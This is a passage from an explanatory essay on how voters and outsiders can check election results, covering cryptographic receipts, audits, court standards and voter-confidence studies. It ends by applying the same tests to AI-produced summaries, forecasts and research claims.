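In the formula, p is the checking rate among the voters whose votes the attacker alters, and that rate can be far below the average. Suppose malware changes votes only on the phones of people who have never installed a checking app, and only one in 1,000 of them checks. The chance of catching at least one of 500 switched votes then falls from 99% to 39%, even though 1% of the town's voters still check. At a polling place, a dishonest worker can use receipts left in the bin to identify ballots that nobody is likely to look up.

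Voters who follow published advice can be just as predictable. If the advice is to challenge one ballot and cast the next, a dishonest device can encrypt the first ballot correctly and cheat on the second. *Verifiable Remote Voting with Paper Assurance* (McMurtry, Boyen and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work showing that the recommended strategies for challenging ballots are not Nash equilibria when people vote remotely, which means that either the voter or the attacker could do better by changing strategy alone.

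Checkers may also live close together. Suppose the town has 20 polling places with 500 voters each, and all 100 checkers vote at two of them because a campaign group was active there. An attacker who doesn't know where the checkers are and switches 100 votes at each of five polling places has a 55% chance of avoiding both groups. If the checkers were spread evenly across the polling places, the attacker would escape detection less than 1% of the time.

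A party or civic group could reduce this problem by collecting copies of receipts at randomly chosen polling places and looking them up on the bulletin board. That would reveal missing or altered entries, but not a machine that encrypted the wrong choice.

### Checks that voters skip or get wrong

In a statement on the CITP Blog, 21 computer scientists said they expect only a tiny fraction of voters to use a separate checking app. Under the Estonian rule quoted by Müller and Truderung, a voter "has an opportunity to verify" that the voting application sent her vote as she wished, but she doesn't have to use it. Swiss rules require that voters receive proof that the system registered their vote as they entered it. A Swiss voter therefore gets a code without asking for one, but she still has to compare it with her sheet to check her vote.

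People also make mistakes with simple checks. McMurtry and colleagues cite studies in which voters failed both at using codes and at checking plain printouts. In the mock election where voters' printouts showed a changed name, only 7% noticed, even though they had nothing to decrypt and didn't need a second device.

The Benaloh challenge is harder, because voters can check only the ballots they discard. The CITP Blog statement calls this "highly counterintuitive for most voters". McMurtry and colleagues add that a Helios voter may be tricked into doing the check improperly. For example, a hacked app could ask whether she wants to challenge her ballot before it shows her the encrypted version. The question looks harmless, but it lets the app encrypt correctly for everyone who says yes and cheat the rest.

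The designers of these systems long paid more attention to security than to ease of use. Dzieduszycka-Suinat and colleagues criticized nearly all the internet voting designs that existed in 2015 for this, and concluded from their initial usability study that making such systems usable would take significant effort.

A research system called sElect has a much simpler check. The voter enters a random tracking number with her vote, and after the count she looks for it beside her vote on the published list. Müller and Truderung object that outsiders have no way to back up the voters' own checks, so false entries can survive if too few voters look. They also point out that people are bad at inventing random numbers. Two voters who both type 123456 and choose the same candidate could each accept the same line on the list as their own, a weakness that clash attacks exploit.

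An altered vote is less likely to lead to a valid complaint if voters check incorrectly or don't report what they find. If 1% of voters check, half of them do it properly and half of those report what they find, then only 0.25% of altered votes lead to a valid complaint. The chance that 500 altered votes produce at least one such complaint is then 71%, compared with 99% if everyone who checked did so properly and reported any problem.

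### What can the voter prove?

Ali and Murray list accountability among the properties a voting system should have, meaning that a voter whose check fails should be able to prove this conclusively to the authorities without revealing how she voted. Existing designs achieve this for only some failures.

A voter whose receipt is missing from the bulletin board has good evidence that something went wrong. In Votegrity, Chaum's two-layer system of 2004, the machine prints a serial number and validating information on both layers. If the online copy is missing or looks different, the voter can show the layer she took home, and anyone can compare it with what is online. The validating information will persuade a sceptic only if the voter could not have produced it herself, so it could be a digital signature made with the authority's secret key. A dishonest machine could print an invalid signature,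 so she should have the receipt tested before she leaves the polling place, for example with the hand-held scanners that Chaum imagined outside the door.

Her evidence is much weaker if the machine encrypted the wrong choice, because challenging a ballot proves what the machine encrypted but not what she selected. Suppose Ann touches "yes" and challenges the ballot, and the random number that the machine reveals shows that it encrypted a no vote. Ann knows that the machine cheated, but an official can answer that she touched "no" by mistake or is lying, and nobody else was in the booth.

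Return codes leave the same gap. If a voter's code sheet gives 4731 for yes and 9086 for no, and the server sends 9086, malware may have changed her vote or she may have voted no. An Estonian voter whose phone displays the wrong candidate has a further problem, because either the phone or the computer could be infected. To settle these disputes, an outsider would have to know how the voter meant to vote, and she has no trustworthy record of that.

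Outsiders can settle a dispute when two official records conflict, but not when an official record conflicts only with the voter's memory. If the challenged machine reveals a random number that does not fit the encrypted ballot it showed earlier, anyone can detect the mismatch by doing the arithmetic, as long as Ann has an authentic copy of that encrypted ballot. If a trustee publishes a false total, the proof fails on every honest checker's computer, so detecting the error does not depend on a voter's word.

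Scantegrity's codes help with some disputes, because someone who complains falsely has to guess a code. If 700 people complained falsely, about one would guess the right two-letter code. Twenty correct codes among 700 complaints would therefore be strong evidence of a real fault, even though no single complaint would be conclusive.

### When honest elections look dishonest

A dishonest voter can also fake evidence of cheating, for example in the postal system that McMurtry and colleagues designed. A voter fills in her ballot on her own device, prints it and mails it. The device also sends an encrypted copy of the vote, which officials publish on the bulletin board with an encrypted tag that links it to the paper vote.

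To make the tag, the device picks two secret numbers, a and b, and publishes a commitment to them. It multiplies the candidate's number by a, adds b and divides by a large prime, and the remainder is the tag. If the prime is 23, a is 5 and b is 9, a vote for candidate 2 gives the tag 5 × 2 + 9 = 19. When the envelope arrives, officials recompute the tag from the paper vote, using encrypted copies of a and b that the voter enclosed, without seeing either number. If someone has changed the paper to candidate 3, the calculation gives 5 × 3 + 9 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 1 and doesn't match the 19 on the board. A corrupt postal worker cannot fix the mismatch without knowing a and b. The voter later checks the board to see whether her vote was confirmed.

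But the voter can cause a mismatch herself by sending the tag 20 with a paper vote for candidate 2. The records will then look the same as if someone had tampered with her ballot. McMurtry and colleagues acknowledge that this may make a correct result look suspicious, and they leave defences to future work.

Officials therefore can't rely on a simple count of complaints. In the town with 10,000 voters, of whom 1% check, an attacker who switches 500 votes will cause five complaints on average. If officials promise to rerun the election after five complaints, any five people could cancel an honest election by lying. If officials demand 50 complaints instead, an attacker could switch almost 5,000 votes and still expect fewer than 50. Even if nobody lies, five of the 100 checkers might misread a code or forget what they chose, and an honest election would then produce as many complaints as one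 with 500 switched votes.

The CITP Blog statement concludes that officials running an internet election have no appropriate response to such complaints. At a polling place, officials can do more than cancel the election or ignore the complaint. They can take the machine out of service and have observers film it encrypting test ballots. If voters marked paper ballots by hand, officials can count those. A few unproven complaints justify either step, because a false complaint then leads to some hours of extra work rather than a cancelled election. An infected phone at home is much harder to investigate, since the malware may have deleted itself before anyone looks, and the phone's owner could have installed it to support a false complaint.

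### Getting a result after a failed check

A voter who catches an error in time may be able to correct her own vote without having to prove the error, but this doesn't help voters who didn't check. In Estonia she can vote again, ideally from a different computer. If a machine fails a Benaloh challenge, she can move to another one.

To correct the election as a whole, officials need a record that the fault did not affect. If a trustee made a false calculation, the encrypted votes are still on the bulletin board and the trustees can repeat the count. If a vote has disappeared from the board, the trustees can reconstruct it from the encrypted information on a Votegrity receipt, but only if the voter kept the receipt. A receipt that shows only a hash of the vote can reveal the loss, but the trustees can't recover the vote from it. If a machine encrypted the wrong choices in a paperless election,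 no correct record exists, so voters have discovered that the result is untrustworthy but nobody can work out the right one.

Ali and Murray call the missing property robustness. A robust system still delivers correct results when some of its parts fail or a few participants misbehave. The International Association for Cryptologic Research learned in 2025 that an election can lack robustness even if every vote is correct and every voter can check their own.

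Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that members of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) used Helios to vote for three directors and four officers from 17 October to 16 November. After one of the three trustees lost his key, the public election page showed that his part of the decryption was missing, so members could confirm why there was no result. The association voided the election and announced a new one, with the same candidates and eligible voters, to run from 21 November to 20 December (IACR, 2025). The trustee resigned and the association appointed a replacement. It said it would require only two of the three keys in future and give trustees clearer written instructions.

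Heise's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers, who had required all three keys, evidently considered collusion a much greater danger than locking themselves out. Suppose each trustee independently has a 2% chance of losing a key. The count fails 5.9% of the time if it needs all three keys, but only 0.12% of the time if any two are enough. Now suppose instead that each trustee independently has a 2% chance of being willing to conspire. The chance that enough of them are willing is 0.0008% under the old rule, which requires all three, and 0.12% under the new rule, which requires two. Under these assumptions, the association has made lost keys about 50 times less likely to stop an election and a conspiracy about 150 times more likely to succeed, although both risks are now small.

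A rerun does not recover the original result, because some members may vote only the first or second time and others may change their minds. An association can accept that and a month's delay. Governments have more at stake, but courts sometimes order a new vote. New South Wales used its online voting system, iVote, for state elections in 2011, 2015 and 2019. When it first used iVote for council elections, the system became overloaded and some people could not get the number they needed to vote. ITPro's *Supreme Court rules NSW elections void after IT glitch* reports that a judge declared the elections void in Kempsey, Singleton and one ward of Shellharbour, even though the failure had shut out only a small number of voters.

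The electoral commission had disclosed the overload and asked the court to throw out the results, so nobody had to prove that a machine had changed a secret vote. The court would have found it much harder to justify the same order if it had only a few voters' word against an apparently normal count.

With paper ballots, officials may not need a rerun. In the postal system of McMurtry and colleagues, officials can set the electronic records aside and count the printed votes. Even if an attacker controls every electronic device, the outcome will be right as long as voters read their printouts, the post is trustworthy, and observers watch officials open the envelopes and count. McMurtry and colleagues note that voters in a Helios election could post paper copies too, although voters could still prove how they had voted. If members of the cryptologists' association had done this, the association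 could have counted the paper votes without the missing key.

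## Do people understand these checks, and do the checks win their trust?

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has set perhaps the strictest standard for how well ordinary people must be able to follow a check. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009), the court held that where officials use electronic voting machines, citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without expert knowledge. The court wanted citizens to have good reasons for trusting a result. Political scientists have used surveys to test whether such reasons lead people to trust it.

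### What the German court required

In the 2005 German federal election, about two million people in five states were eligible to vote on machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored the votes only in an electronic memory module and could print the totals at the end of election day. Two people challenged the use of the machines. The interior ministry had refused to release the manufacturer's documents or the test reports, citing company secrets.

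The court based its standard on the constitutional principle that elections are public. It reasoned that elections concern the whole people, so citizens must monitor them and not rely only on officials' duty to run them properly. Each voter must be able to confirm, without detailed knowledge of computers, that the system has recorded her vote truthfully, either for the count or for a later recount. An on-screen message that the machine has registered her vote does not meet this requirement, and neither does a printed total, which shows only whether the machine processed as many votes as there were voters.

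The judges also held that official testing of the machines could not make up for the missing check. Publishing test reports or source code would help little, they said, because only interested specialists can evaluate them and because they concern a stage long before the vote. The judges allowed some exceptions to the principle, such as postal voting, where the public can monitor less but more people can take part. They saw no comparable reason to exempt the machines, since neither ballot secrecy nor a quick result requires an uncheckable count. They still let the 2005 result stand.

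The judgment allows a machine to count the votes if there is a separate record that the voter can inspect. The court's examples include a paper ballot that a scanner reads, and a printout that the voter checks before casting her vote and that officials keep. The court expressly left undecided whether any other technology could meet the standard.

### Would a proof or a sample be enough?

Gat (2026) argues in *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* that the judgment effectively disqualifies systems that depend on zero-knowledge proofs or homomorphic encryption, because voters need software to check them. The judgment itself does not go that far, since the judges left open the use of other technologies, but their reasoning counts against a system with no paper record.

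A published proof answers one of the court's objections to published source code. The code comes too early to show more than what a machine is supposed to do, while a proof concerns the votes that the authority actually counted. But only specialists can evaluate the proof. A voter can run a program that displays "verified", but then she is trusting a display again. A second program by a different author would make it harder to deceive her, though she probably couldn't read that one either.

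Some cryptographic checks are easy to carry out but hard to understand. A Swiss voter needs no training to compare the code on her screen with the one on her sheet. But to know why a match means that the system recorded her vote correctly, she has to understand how the servers produced the code and why malware could not have known it. The court said that each citizen must be able to "comprehend and verify" the central steps.

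Risk-limiting audits come closer to the standard because they start from paper. A voter who marks a ballot by hand can see what it records, and anybody can watch people read the sampled ballots. Only the decision to stop the audit requires statistics. In a ballot-polling audit, an observer can update the score with a pocket calculator, but it is harder to understand why a particular score is enough to stop. The simplest comparison audit is easier to explain because a secondary-school student can work out how unlikely a long run of matches would be if many of the machine's records were wrong.

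The judgment does not discuss sampling, so it is unclear whether the court would accept an audit as the only check on a machine count. Officials could more easily defend an audit if citizens could also demand a full hand count, which needs no statistics. Similarly, when voters mark paper ballots in a system such as ElectionGuard, the paper can meet the court's standard, and the encrypted record is an extra check for those who can use it.

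### Choosing whom to rely on

Defenders of these methods can reply that hardly anyone checks an election personally under any system. In a hand count, most people rely on the few who watch, often observers from a party they support. Benaloh and colleagues argue that end-to-end verification improves on this because voters don't have to trust the officials, the software or even the observers. A voter who can't test the proofs herself can use a program from a group she trusts, such as her own party. One competent programmer could also check the count for a whole country, while a party would need thousands of volunteers to watch every table.

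Most people do delegate the checking, but delegating to a program differs from delegating to an observer. If observers at a hand count disagree about a ballot, anyone can look at it. If one party's program accepts the published total and another's rejects it, most voters cannot tell which program is faulty. An expert can point to the calculation that fails, but voters then have to decide which expert to believe. A cybersecurity specialist told Haney and colleagues that a verifier's error report, correct or not, could make the whole election look compromised over a relatively small fault.

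The observer is also doing something the voter could have done herself, so she can question him about it and judge his answers. She would find it much harder to question a programmer about a failed proof.

Choosing a verifier is still much better than having to trust the election authority, especially if the choices include a losing party, which would gain from exposing a false count. It does not satisfy the German court, which wanted citizens to be able to verify the election themselves. Choosing a verifier would also work better if the parties agreed before the election how to settle disagreements between their programs.

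### What election experts expect

Between March and June 2024, Haney and colleagues interviewed 33 people with long experience of American elections, averaging more than 23 years among those who stated it. Nine specialized in cybersecurity, nine in running or supporting elections, eight in accessibility and seven in usability. Asked to describe end-to-end verifiable voting in their own words, 30 tried, and 22 gave a reasonable description, which meant mentioning at least one of its three links. Another five got part of it wrong. Four people misunderstood how it protects ballot secrecy, and two confused it with ballot tracking. Ordinary voters have less experience with elections, so they will probably find the idea at least as confusing.

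Supporters said voters deserve direct evidence instead of assurances that good people are in charge. But six of the nine cybersecurity experts doubted that the technology would be effective or practical. One of the nine said, "You can't create voter confidence with math." The usability experts were also mostly negative.

The experts often mentioned complexity as a drawback. People expect voting to end when they hand in their ballot, and a receipt gives them another task. A voter who looks up her receipt hoping to see her ballot may find only a string of codes. Another may wrongly conclude that her vote is no longer secret. Blind voters may be unable to read a code printed on paper. One expert added that telling people about extra security can alarm those who had not been worried.

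A more basic objection was that receipts do not address what most sceptical voters doubt. Haney and colleagues cite polls in which most voters were already confident that local officials counted their own votes accurately. Several of the experts said voters worry more about other people's votes, such as those of ineligible people, or about extra ballots. To look for ineligible or invented voters, outsiders need an accurate voter register more than they need cryptography.

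Voters in real elections have reacted more favourably than these predictions suggest. Haney and colleagues list four small American elections that used end-to-end systems, in Takoma Park, Maryland (2009), Fulton, Wisconsin (2020), Preston, Idaho (2022), and College Park, Maryland (2023). Voters leaving the polls reported few difficulties, and many said the new checks made them more confident. Some did not understand what the technology did, or saw no need for it because they already trusted their local officials.

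Good communication may explain part of the success. The organizers used town hall meetings, practice voting and plain-language guides, and one expert praised a handout that never mentioned encryption or security. But the exit interviews did not cover what happened when people later looked up their votes, so they are better evidence that voters liked having the option than that they could use it. The main study is also limited because Haney and colleagues interviewed no serving election officials and asked experts to predict voters' reactions instead of asking voters.

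Two of the experts compared the technology to air travel, since passengers trust planes without understanding what makes them safe. Haney and colleagues reply that passengers at least understand what a plane does. Passengers also have plenty of evidence that planes arrive safely, but a wrong election result can look the same as a correct one.

European research on internet voting suggests that people can trust a system without understanding it. Haney and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which voters' misconceptions did not necessarily make them less willing to use a system. In Estonia, trust in institutions was key to trust in online voting. But another team found that voters will not verify their votes unless they understand why they should, which is a problem for systems that depend on voters' checks to catch fraud.

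### Lottery balls and printed lists

Gat tries to remove the need for expertise altogether. He calls a voting system software-free verifiable if a voter can check both her own vote and the total in a reasonable time, even if all the software she uses is working for the attacker. The system he proposes replaces encryption with random numbers drawn by a machine like those used in lotteries:

1. In the booth, a transparent device mixes numbered balls and draws a number, which stays visible. The voting machine scans it.
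2. The voter chooses a candidate on a touchscreen. The machine marks her choice on an ordinary paper ballot.
3. The machine also prints a receipt with one line for each candidate. The number she saw drawn appears beside her candidate. Beside each of the others is the number of an earlier voter who chose that candidate.
4. She checks the mark on the ballot and compares the number beside her candidate with the balls. If both are right, she puts the ballot in a sealed box and takes the receipt home.
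5. After the polls close, the authority publishes every number with the candidate its owner chose. She looks for hers.

Every number on the receipt belongs to a vote on the public list, so someone who sees the receipt normally cannot tell which number is the voter's. Before opening, polling-station staff cast some dummy votes for every candidate to provide numbers for the first receipts, and officials subtract the dummy votes at the end.

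Nobody could add up millions of entries by hand, so Gat divides the list into clusters of about 5,000 votes, each combining several polling stations that are far apart. Each cluster's printed list is sorted by candidate, and its entries have serial numbers. If Jones's votes run from line 2,311 to line 4,205 and ten of them are dummy votes, Jones has 4,205 − 2,311 + 1 − 10 = 1,885 votes. A reader also has to check that the serial numbers have no gaps.

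The authority combines every ten clusters into a group, then every ten groups into a larger group. With ten million voters, there would be 2,000 clusters and 20 of the larger groups. A voter can check that the 20 totals add up to the national result, that the ten subtotals in her larger group add up to its total, and that the ten cluster totals in her smaller group add up to its subtotal. She adds 40 figures for each candidate. This confirms her own cluster and its place in the national total, but other people have to check the other 1,999 clusters.

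If voters find errors in the list, they can present their receipts, and officials then count the paper ballots by hand. The machine prints each receipt on paper that is hard to forge and signs it digitally. A receipt is much better evidence than a voter's memory of what she chose, although checking the digital signature requires software. A random sample of the paper ballots provides a further check.

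Gat calculates how well printed lists would work if an attacker controlled every voting machine and every voter's phone. In his example, ten million people vote and the true result is 51–49. The attacker switches 200,000 votes and knows that half of them belong to people who will not check. Gat finds that 1,000 careful readers of the printed lists would have a 99.5% chance of producing at least ten complaints. But the attacker needs to switch only slightly more than 100,000 votes to change the winner, and Gat assumes he knows 100,000 that he can alter safely. Readers of the lists would be very unlikely to notice anything. The audit of the paper ballots would have to catch the fraud, and the reported margin would be so narrow that the audit would almost certainly become a full hand count.

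Gat's simplicity comes with weaker protection against coercion. A voter gets her number before she chooses a candidate, so a bully can tell her to choose Smith if the number is even and Jones if it is odd. If her receipt shows an odd number beside Smith and an even number beside Jones, she must have disobeyed, whichever number is hers. A husband who recognizes his own number on his wife's receipt learns that she did not vote for his candidate. Combining distant polling stations makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

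Vote buyers could also exploit the numbers, for example by paying the first person who sends in a number that later appears beside their candidate. Other people's receipts may show the same number, so the real voter would have to send it quickly, but a phone in the booth gives her a head start. Anyone who sees a receipt and has access to the authority's private data can also work out how the person voted. Gat argues that large vote-buying schemes would become public knowledge, and that postal ballots and phones already let people prove how they voted, but neither argument helps someone who is afraid of a relative.

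Gat's paper is a single-author preprint. He predicts that a simple check will persuade many more people to verify their votes, but he has not tested the system on voters. In his example, a voter has to compare a 12-digit number with a row of balls, and most voters in the mock election missed even a changed name on their printouts. The recount also depends on voters looking at the ballot that the machine marked for them. Still, the proposal shows that the public can add up an election's votes without cryptography, and what secrecy they would give up to do so.

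### Does hearing about an audit raise confidence?

Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023), in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, tested this on 2,000 Americans recruited by the polling company YouGov. In the first of the working paper's two main experiments, everyone read that a Democrat had won a presidential election. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that an audit had left the outcome unchanged. Two more groups read about the unchanged outcome and the size of the difference the audit had found in the vote count, which was 0.02% for one group and 1% for the other.

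Learning that an audit had taken place had no measurable effect. People who were also shown a figure for the difference were slightly more confident that the candidate with the most votes had won. Their confidence rose by an estimated 0.060 when the figure was 0.02% and 0.055 when it was 1%, with standard errors of about 0.027, and the information explained less than 1% of the variation in people's answers. It did not significantly change their confidence that the election was accurate and secure or that officials had counted votes as voters intended. Only these two of the researchers' nine comparisons were statistically significant, so this is weak evidence even for a small effect.

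In the second experiment, people compared pairs of imaginary counties and chose the one whose results seemed more reliable. The counties' audits differed in several ways:

| Feature of the audit | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|
| Publishing the results | The largest increase of any feature. Keeping the results from the public caused the largest decrease. |
| Share of votes audited | Auditing 10% raised confidence and auditing 1% lowered it. |
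| Who carried it out | An outside contractor raised confidence. State or local officials made no clear difference. |
| Errors found (0, 10 or 100 ballots) | No consistent effect. |

*Results from Jaffe and colleagues.*

The finding about the share of votes is a problem for risk-limiting audits, whose main advantage is that they can confirm a clear winner with very few ballots. Boulder County's sample in the 2026 primary was about 0.3% of the ballots cast, and the sample that would have confirmed California's 2008 presidential result was about 0.0007%. People who don't know that the size of the electorate hardly matters may think such an audit is weak. Jaffe and colleagues did not test whether explaining this would change people's minds.

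Republicans were much more likely to trust an election that a Republican had won, and Democrats were much less likely to, so the effects cancelled out in the sample as a whole. Republicans and independents strongly preferred audits conducted by outside contractors, while Democrats trusted them less. Jaffe and colleagues connect this with the disputed reviews of the 2020 election in Arizona and Wisconsin, for which Republicans had hired outsiders. The parties agreed on most other features of audits.

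Two other experiments showed people information from real audits and found clearer benefits. *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* describes a large survey experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to see a graphic about either one place's audit or recycling. The audit graphics showed the procedure, the results or both, and each version raised the share of people who were confident in that place's elections. The benefit seemed limited to the place that held the audit, so a successful audit in one county may do little for confidence in the national result.

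Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, surveyed 2,439 people in Florida. Some saw their own county's audit report, others saw an interactive website with audit results and ballot images from Leon County, and a control group saw neither. The researchers conclude that seeing an audit can increase confidence, that the format matters, and that interactive websites are promising.

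These studies measured opinions soon after people read about an audit, usually without a losing candidate calling it a sham, so they show what audit information can do under favourable conditions. They also suggest that officials should publish an audit's findings instead of just announcing that it took place.

### Reasons to trust, and trust

An audit can correct a wrong result without anyone hearing about it, and people can become more confident without new evidence about the count. The Center for Transparent and Trusted Elections' *Surveying Public Trust in American Elections* reports that trust rose to high levels across the political spectrum shortly after the 2024 presidential election, then fell significantly among Democrats, Republicans and independents over the following year. Of the 11,406 eligible voters surveyed, 60% were confident that officials would count votes accurately nationwide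 in 2026.

Changes in how officials checked ballots don't easily explain such a rise and fall. States United's *Tracking Attitudes About Voters' Confidence in Elections* suggests that confidence rose after the election partly because influential officials stopped claiming that elections were fraudulent. States United is an advocacy group, and it offers this only as a likely explanation. But the explanation fits the experiment by Jaffe and colleagues, in which people's trust depended on which party had won.

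Evidence can also change how well supported people think a belief is without changing the belief itself. *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) gives strong grounds for accepting that year's count, but many Republicans continued to doubt that Joe Biden had won legitimately. According to the white paper *Voter trust* (2023), the share of Republicans who said their doubt rested on solid evidence fell from 54% to 33%, while the share who said it rested only on suspicion rose from 15% to 30%. The paper links the change to accumulating evidence against the fraud claims, only part of which came from audits. It also warns that some attempts to build trust may backfire.

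If officials measure the success of an audit only by how many people trust the result, they may choose whatever sounds reassuring. A better goal is for confidence to follow the evidence, and so to fall when an audit is badly run or finds serious errors. The German court meant something similar by "well-founded trust". Publishing the full results raised confidence more than any other feature in the experiment, and it also lets a sceptic repeat the calculation.

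Even someone close to the evidence may refuse to endorse a result for reasons that an audit does not address. In July 2026, a member of Boulder County's canvass board, which certifies the county's election results, declined to certify the primary after its audit had found no discrepancies. The member cited objections to state election policy, which a person could hold while accepting everything the audit found. One refusal is weak evidence of how people generally respond to audits, but it shows that a board member can use certification to protest something else.

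## Which AI-produced conclusions resemble an election count?

People can check an election because its result is a total of many small items, each of which someone can examine. Some AI-produced conclusions have the same form. Suppose a city plans to allow taller apartment buildings and asks residents for comments. An AI system processes the 10,000 replies and reports four findings: most respondents oppose the plan, respondents worry about cost and fairness, the plan will raise rents, and the city should drop it. Residents could check the first finding much as they check an election result, but reading every comment would not settle the last two.

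Weinberg (2026) reports in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that AI helped Fort Collins, Colorado, handle more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use question. Weinberg adds that there are international norms for monitoring electoral technology, but almost none for AI tools like these.

### Five conditions for lay checking

First, the set of items must be complete, and nobody may change it once the check begins. Election officials use the ballot manifest and a hash commitment for this. Suppose the AI system counts 6,000 comments against the plan and 4,000 for it, but city staff had already lost 2,500 supportive emails. Supporters were ahead by 6,500 to 6,000, yet someone who rereads all 10,000 surviving comments will find no mistake in the count.

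Ordinary people must also be able to read an item and say what it counts for. They can easily do this with a paper ballot, but they can't with an encrypted vote. They can usually do it with comments, but in one of Weinberg's hypothetical examples, a state receives 15,000 responses in English, Spanish and Mandarin. A checker who reads only English would have to trust a translator for the Spanish and Mandarin responses.

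People who can read every item still need a public rule for turning the items into a result. Suppose 4,500 comments oppose the plan, 4,000 support it, and 1,500 support it only if the city limits buildings to six storeys. Then 60% oppose the plan if the conditional supporters count as opponents, but 55% support it if they count as supporters. City staff who choose the rule after seeing these numbers can therefore choose which side has the majority.

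Since few people will read 10,000 comments, most checks have to use a sample, and nobody should be able to influence which comments are in it. If the AI system put 2,000 comments in the wrong category, 30 comments drawn at random would include at least one of them 99.9% of the time. But staff who chose the 30 comments could easily avoid every error. They could also correct the labels in the sample if they knew in advance which comments the checkers would draw.

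Finally, people need a remedy they trust if the check fails. Without one, a failed check only leads to an argument about whom to believe. The city could promise that people will then read every comment, which would be the equivalent of a full hand count. At two minutes each, 10,000 comments would take 333 hours, or about eight weeks for one full-time reader.

The four findings meet these conditions to very different degrees:

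| Finding | Complete set of items | Readable items | Public rule | Random sample | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most respondents oppose the plan | Yes, if the city keeps every comment | Mostly | Yes, once the city defines the categories | Yes | People read every comment |
| Respondents worry about cost and fairness | Yes, if the city keeps every comment | Mostly | In part | Yes, but it can miss rare concerns | People write a new summary, which others may dispute |
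| The plan will raise rents | No | Specialists can read the data and models | No agreed rule | Only of past forecasts or parts of the analysis | Wait for events, which may not reveal the cause |
| The city should drop the plan | No | People can read the reasons | No, it depends on values | No | Voters or their representatives decide |

### Counts and summaries

Even the count differs from an election in two ways. People will disagree more often about a rambling or sarcastic comment than about a filled oval. The city also has no register of people entitled to comment, so one campaign group could send 3,000 nearly identical letters, and readers would confirm that the AI system had labelled every one correctly. A successful check therefore supports claims only about respondents. The city would need a proper opinion survey to claim that most residents oppose the plan.

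Readers can check part of a summary in the same way. One comment about cost is enough to show that somebody worries about it, and readers can count how many others do. Deciding what the summary should have included is harder. Weinberg imagines a transit plan that attracts 10,000 comments, 200 of them about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. Summarization software may fold these 200 into a vague category such as "community impact" or drop them. A random sample of 100 comments would contain two of them on average, and none 13% of the time. Even a reader who found two couldn't call the summary wrong, because nobody had decided how common a concern must be to deserve a mention.

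The city could decide this in advance, for example by requiring the report to name every concern that at least 1% of respondents raise. The summary would then be a list of counts that readers could check one by one. But somebody still has to decide which comments express the same concern. In Weinberg's example of the 15,000 health care responses, people disagree over whether to put rural clinics or urban hospitals first, but the summary presents this as broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". Nearly every comment in a sample might fit that label, so readers would discover the disagreement only if they asked what respondents disagreed about.

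Weinberg proposes independent tests of summarization tools, and would bar any tool that protects dissenting and rare views less well than human summarizers do. Such tests could screen out bad tools, but like trial runs of a voting machine, they cannot show that a tool worked on a particular occasion. Contributors might catch some omissions themselves if they could trace what happened to their own comments.

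### Forecasts

The claim that the plan will raise rents is about the housing market, so even if all 10,000 respondents predict higher rents, their comments show only what they expect. Waiting may not settle the question either, because nobody can observe what rents would have been if the city had rejected the plan. If rents rise by 4% after the city adopts the plan, the plan may have caused the increase, or rents might have risen by 6% without it.

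A forecaster's record is easier to check. If a company publishes 200 dated forecasts from its AI system, each with a rule for deciding whether it came true, anyone can count the successes. A good record is a reason to take the system's next forecast seriously, but it doesn't show that the forecast about rents is right.

Checkers can also examine how the AI system reached its conclusion. Eigner, Süli and Hollós propose a way to do this for AI-produced research in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026). They point to OpenAI's release of more than 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, too many for human referees to read in a reasonable time. They argue that software will have to do most of the checking, but that people need to know what it checked.

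They distinguish the claim, which is what the researcher states in words, from what a computer actually runs, such as a statistical script or a theorem in a formal language. Good software gives a reliable answer about the script or formal theorem, but the AI system that wrote it may have changed the question. For the rent forecast, it might write a script that compares rents in districts with and without tall buildings. The script could correctly find higher rents near tall buildings without showing that the buildings caused them. Eigner and colleagues cite a mathematical result that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation into formal mathematics is faithful. They conclude that a person must decide at four points:

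1. Before any software runs, the researcher states the claims and what would count as confirming them. Nobody may quietly replace a claim with an easier one afterwards.
2. Several programs of different kinds check each claim, and the AI system describes in plain words what each program tested. The researcher compares these descriptions with the claims and reviews how the system interpreted any ambiguous wording.
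3. An auditor, who may be another AI system, looks for remaining mismatches. The researcher decides whether to retry, accept or abandon each claim.
4. The researcher accepts or rejects the final verdicts and confirms a record of which decisions came from a person and which from the AI system.

Eigner and colleagues tried the software stage on two short mathematical claims. One was that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The AI system had the programs test both readings. Two of the three programs refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while the third reached no conclusion on either. The researcher has to say which reading was intended. The city could treat its 1,500 conditional comments the same way, by publishing both totals and explaining the difference.

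Fixing the claims first serves the same purpose as committing to the machine count before the dice roll. But in this framework, the researcher responsible for the claim makes the decision and has to understand the subject. The framework also has no counterpart to the independent evidence of a hand count, because one AI system writes the instructions for all the programs. If it misreads a claim the same way each time, the programs will give matching answers to the wrong question.

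Eigner and colleagues have not measured how many errors their method catches, and they did not run the audit stage on their example. They say the method doesn't cover empirical claims that need testing against real-world data. For the rent forecast, the method might show that a computer carried out the analysis the researcher wanted, but economists would still have to argue about whether it was the right analysis.

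### Recommendations

A recommendation depends on what people value as well as on what will happen. Two residents can agree that a housing plan will add 500 homes and raise nearby rents by 2%, but disagree about whether to adopt it. Neither has necessarily misread the evidence, so a checker may have no error to find.

The city could announce in advance that it will drop any plan that most respondents oppose. The recommendation would then follow from the count, and residents could check it. But adopting that rule is a political choice, and the rule would favour whoever can organize the most comments. Without such a rule, residents can check the facts behind a recommendation, but they have to judge the recommendation for themselves.

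### Drawing lots from a list that software prepared

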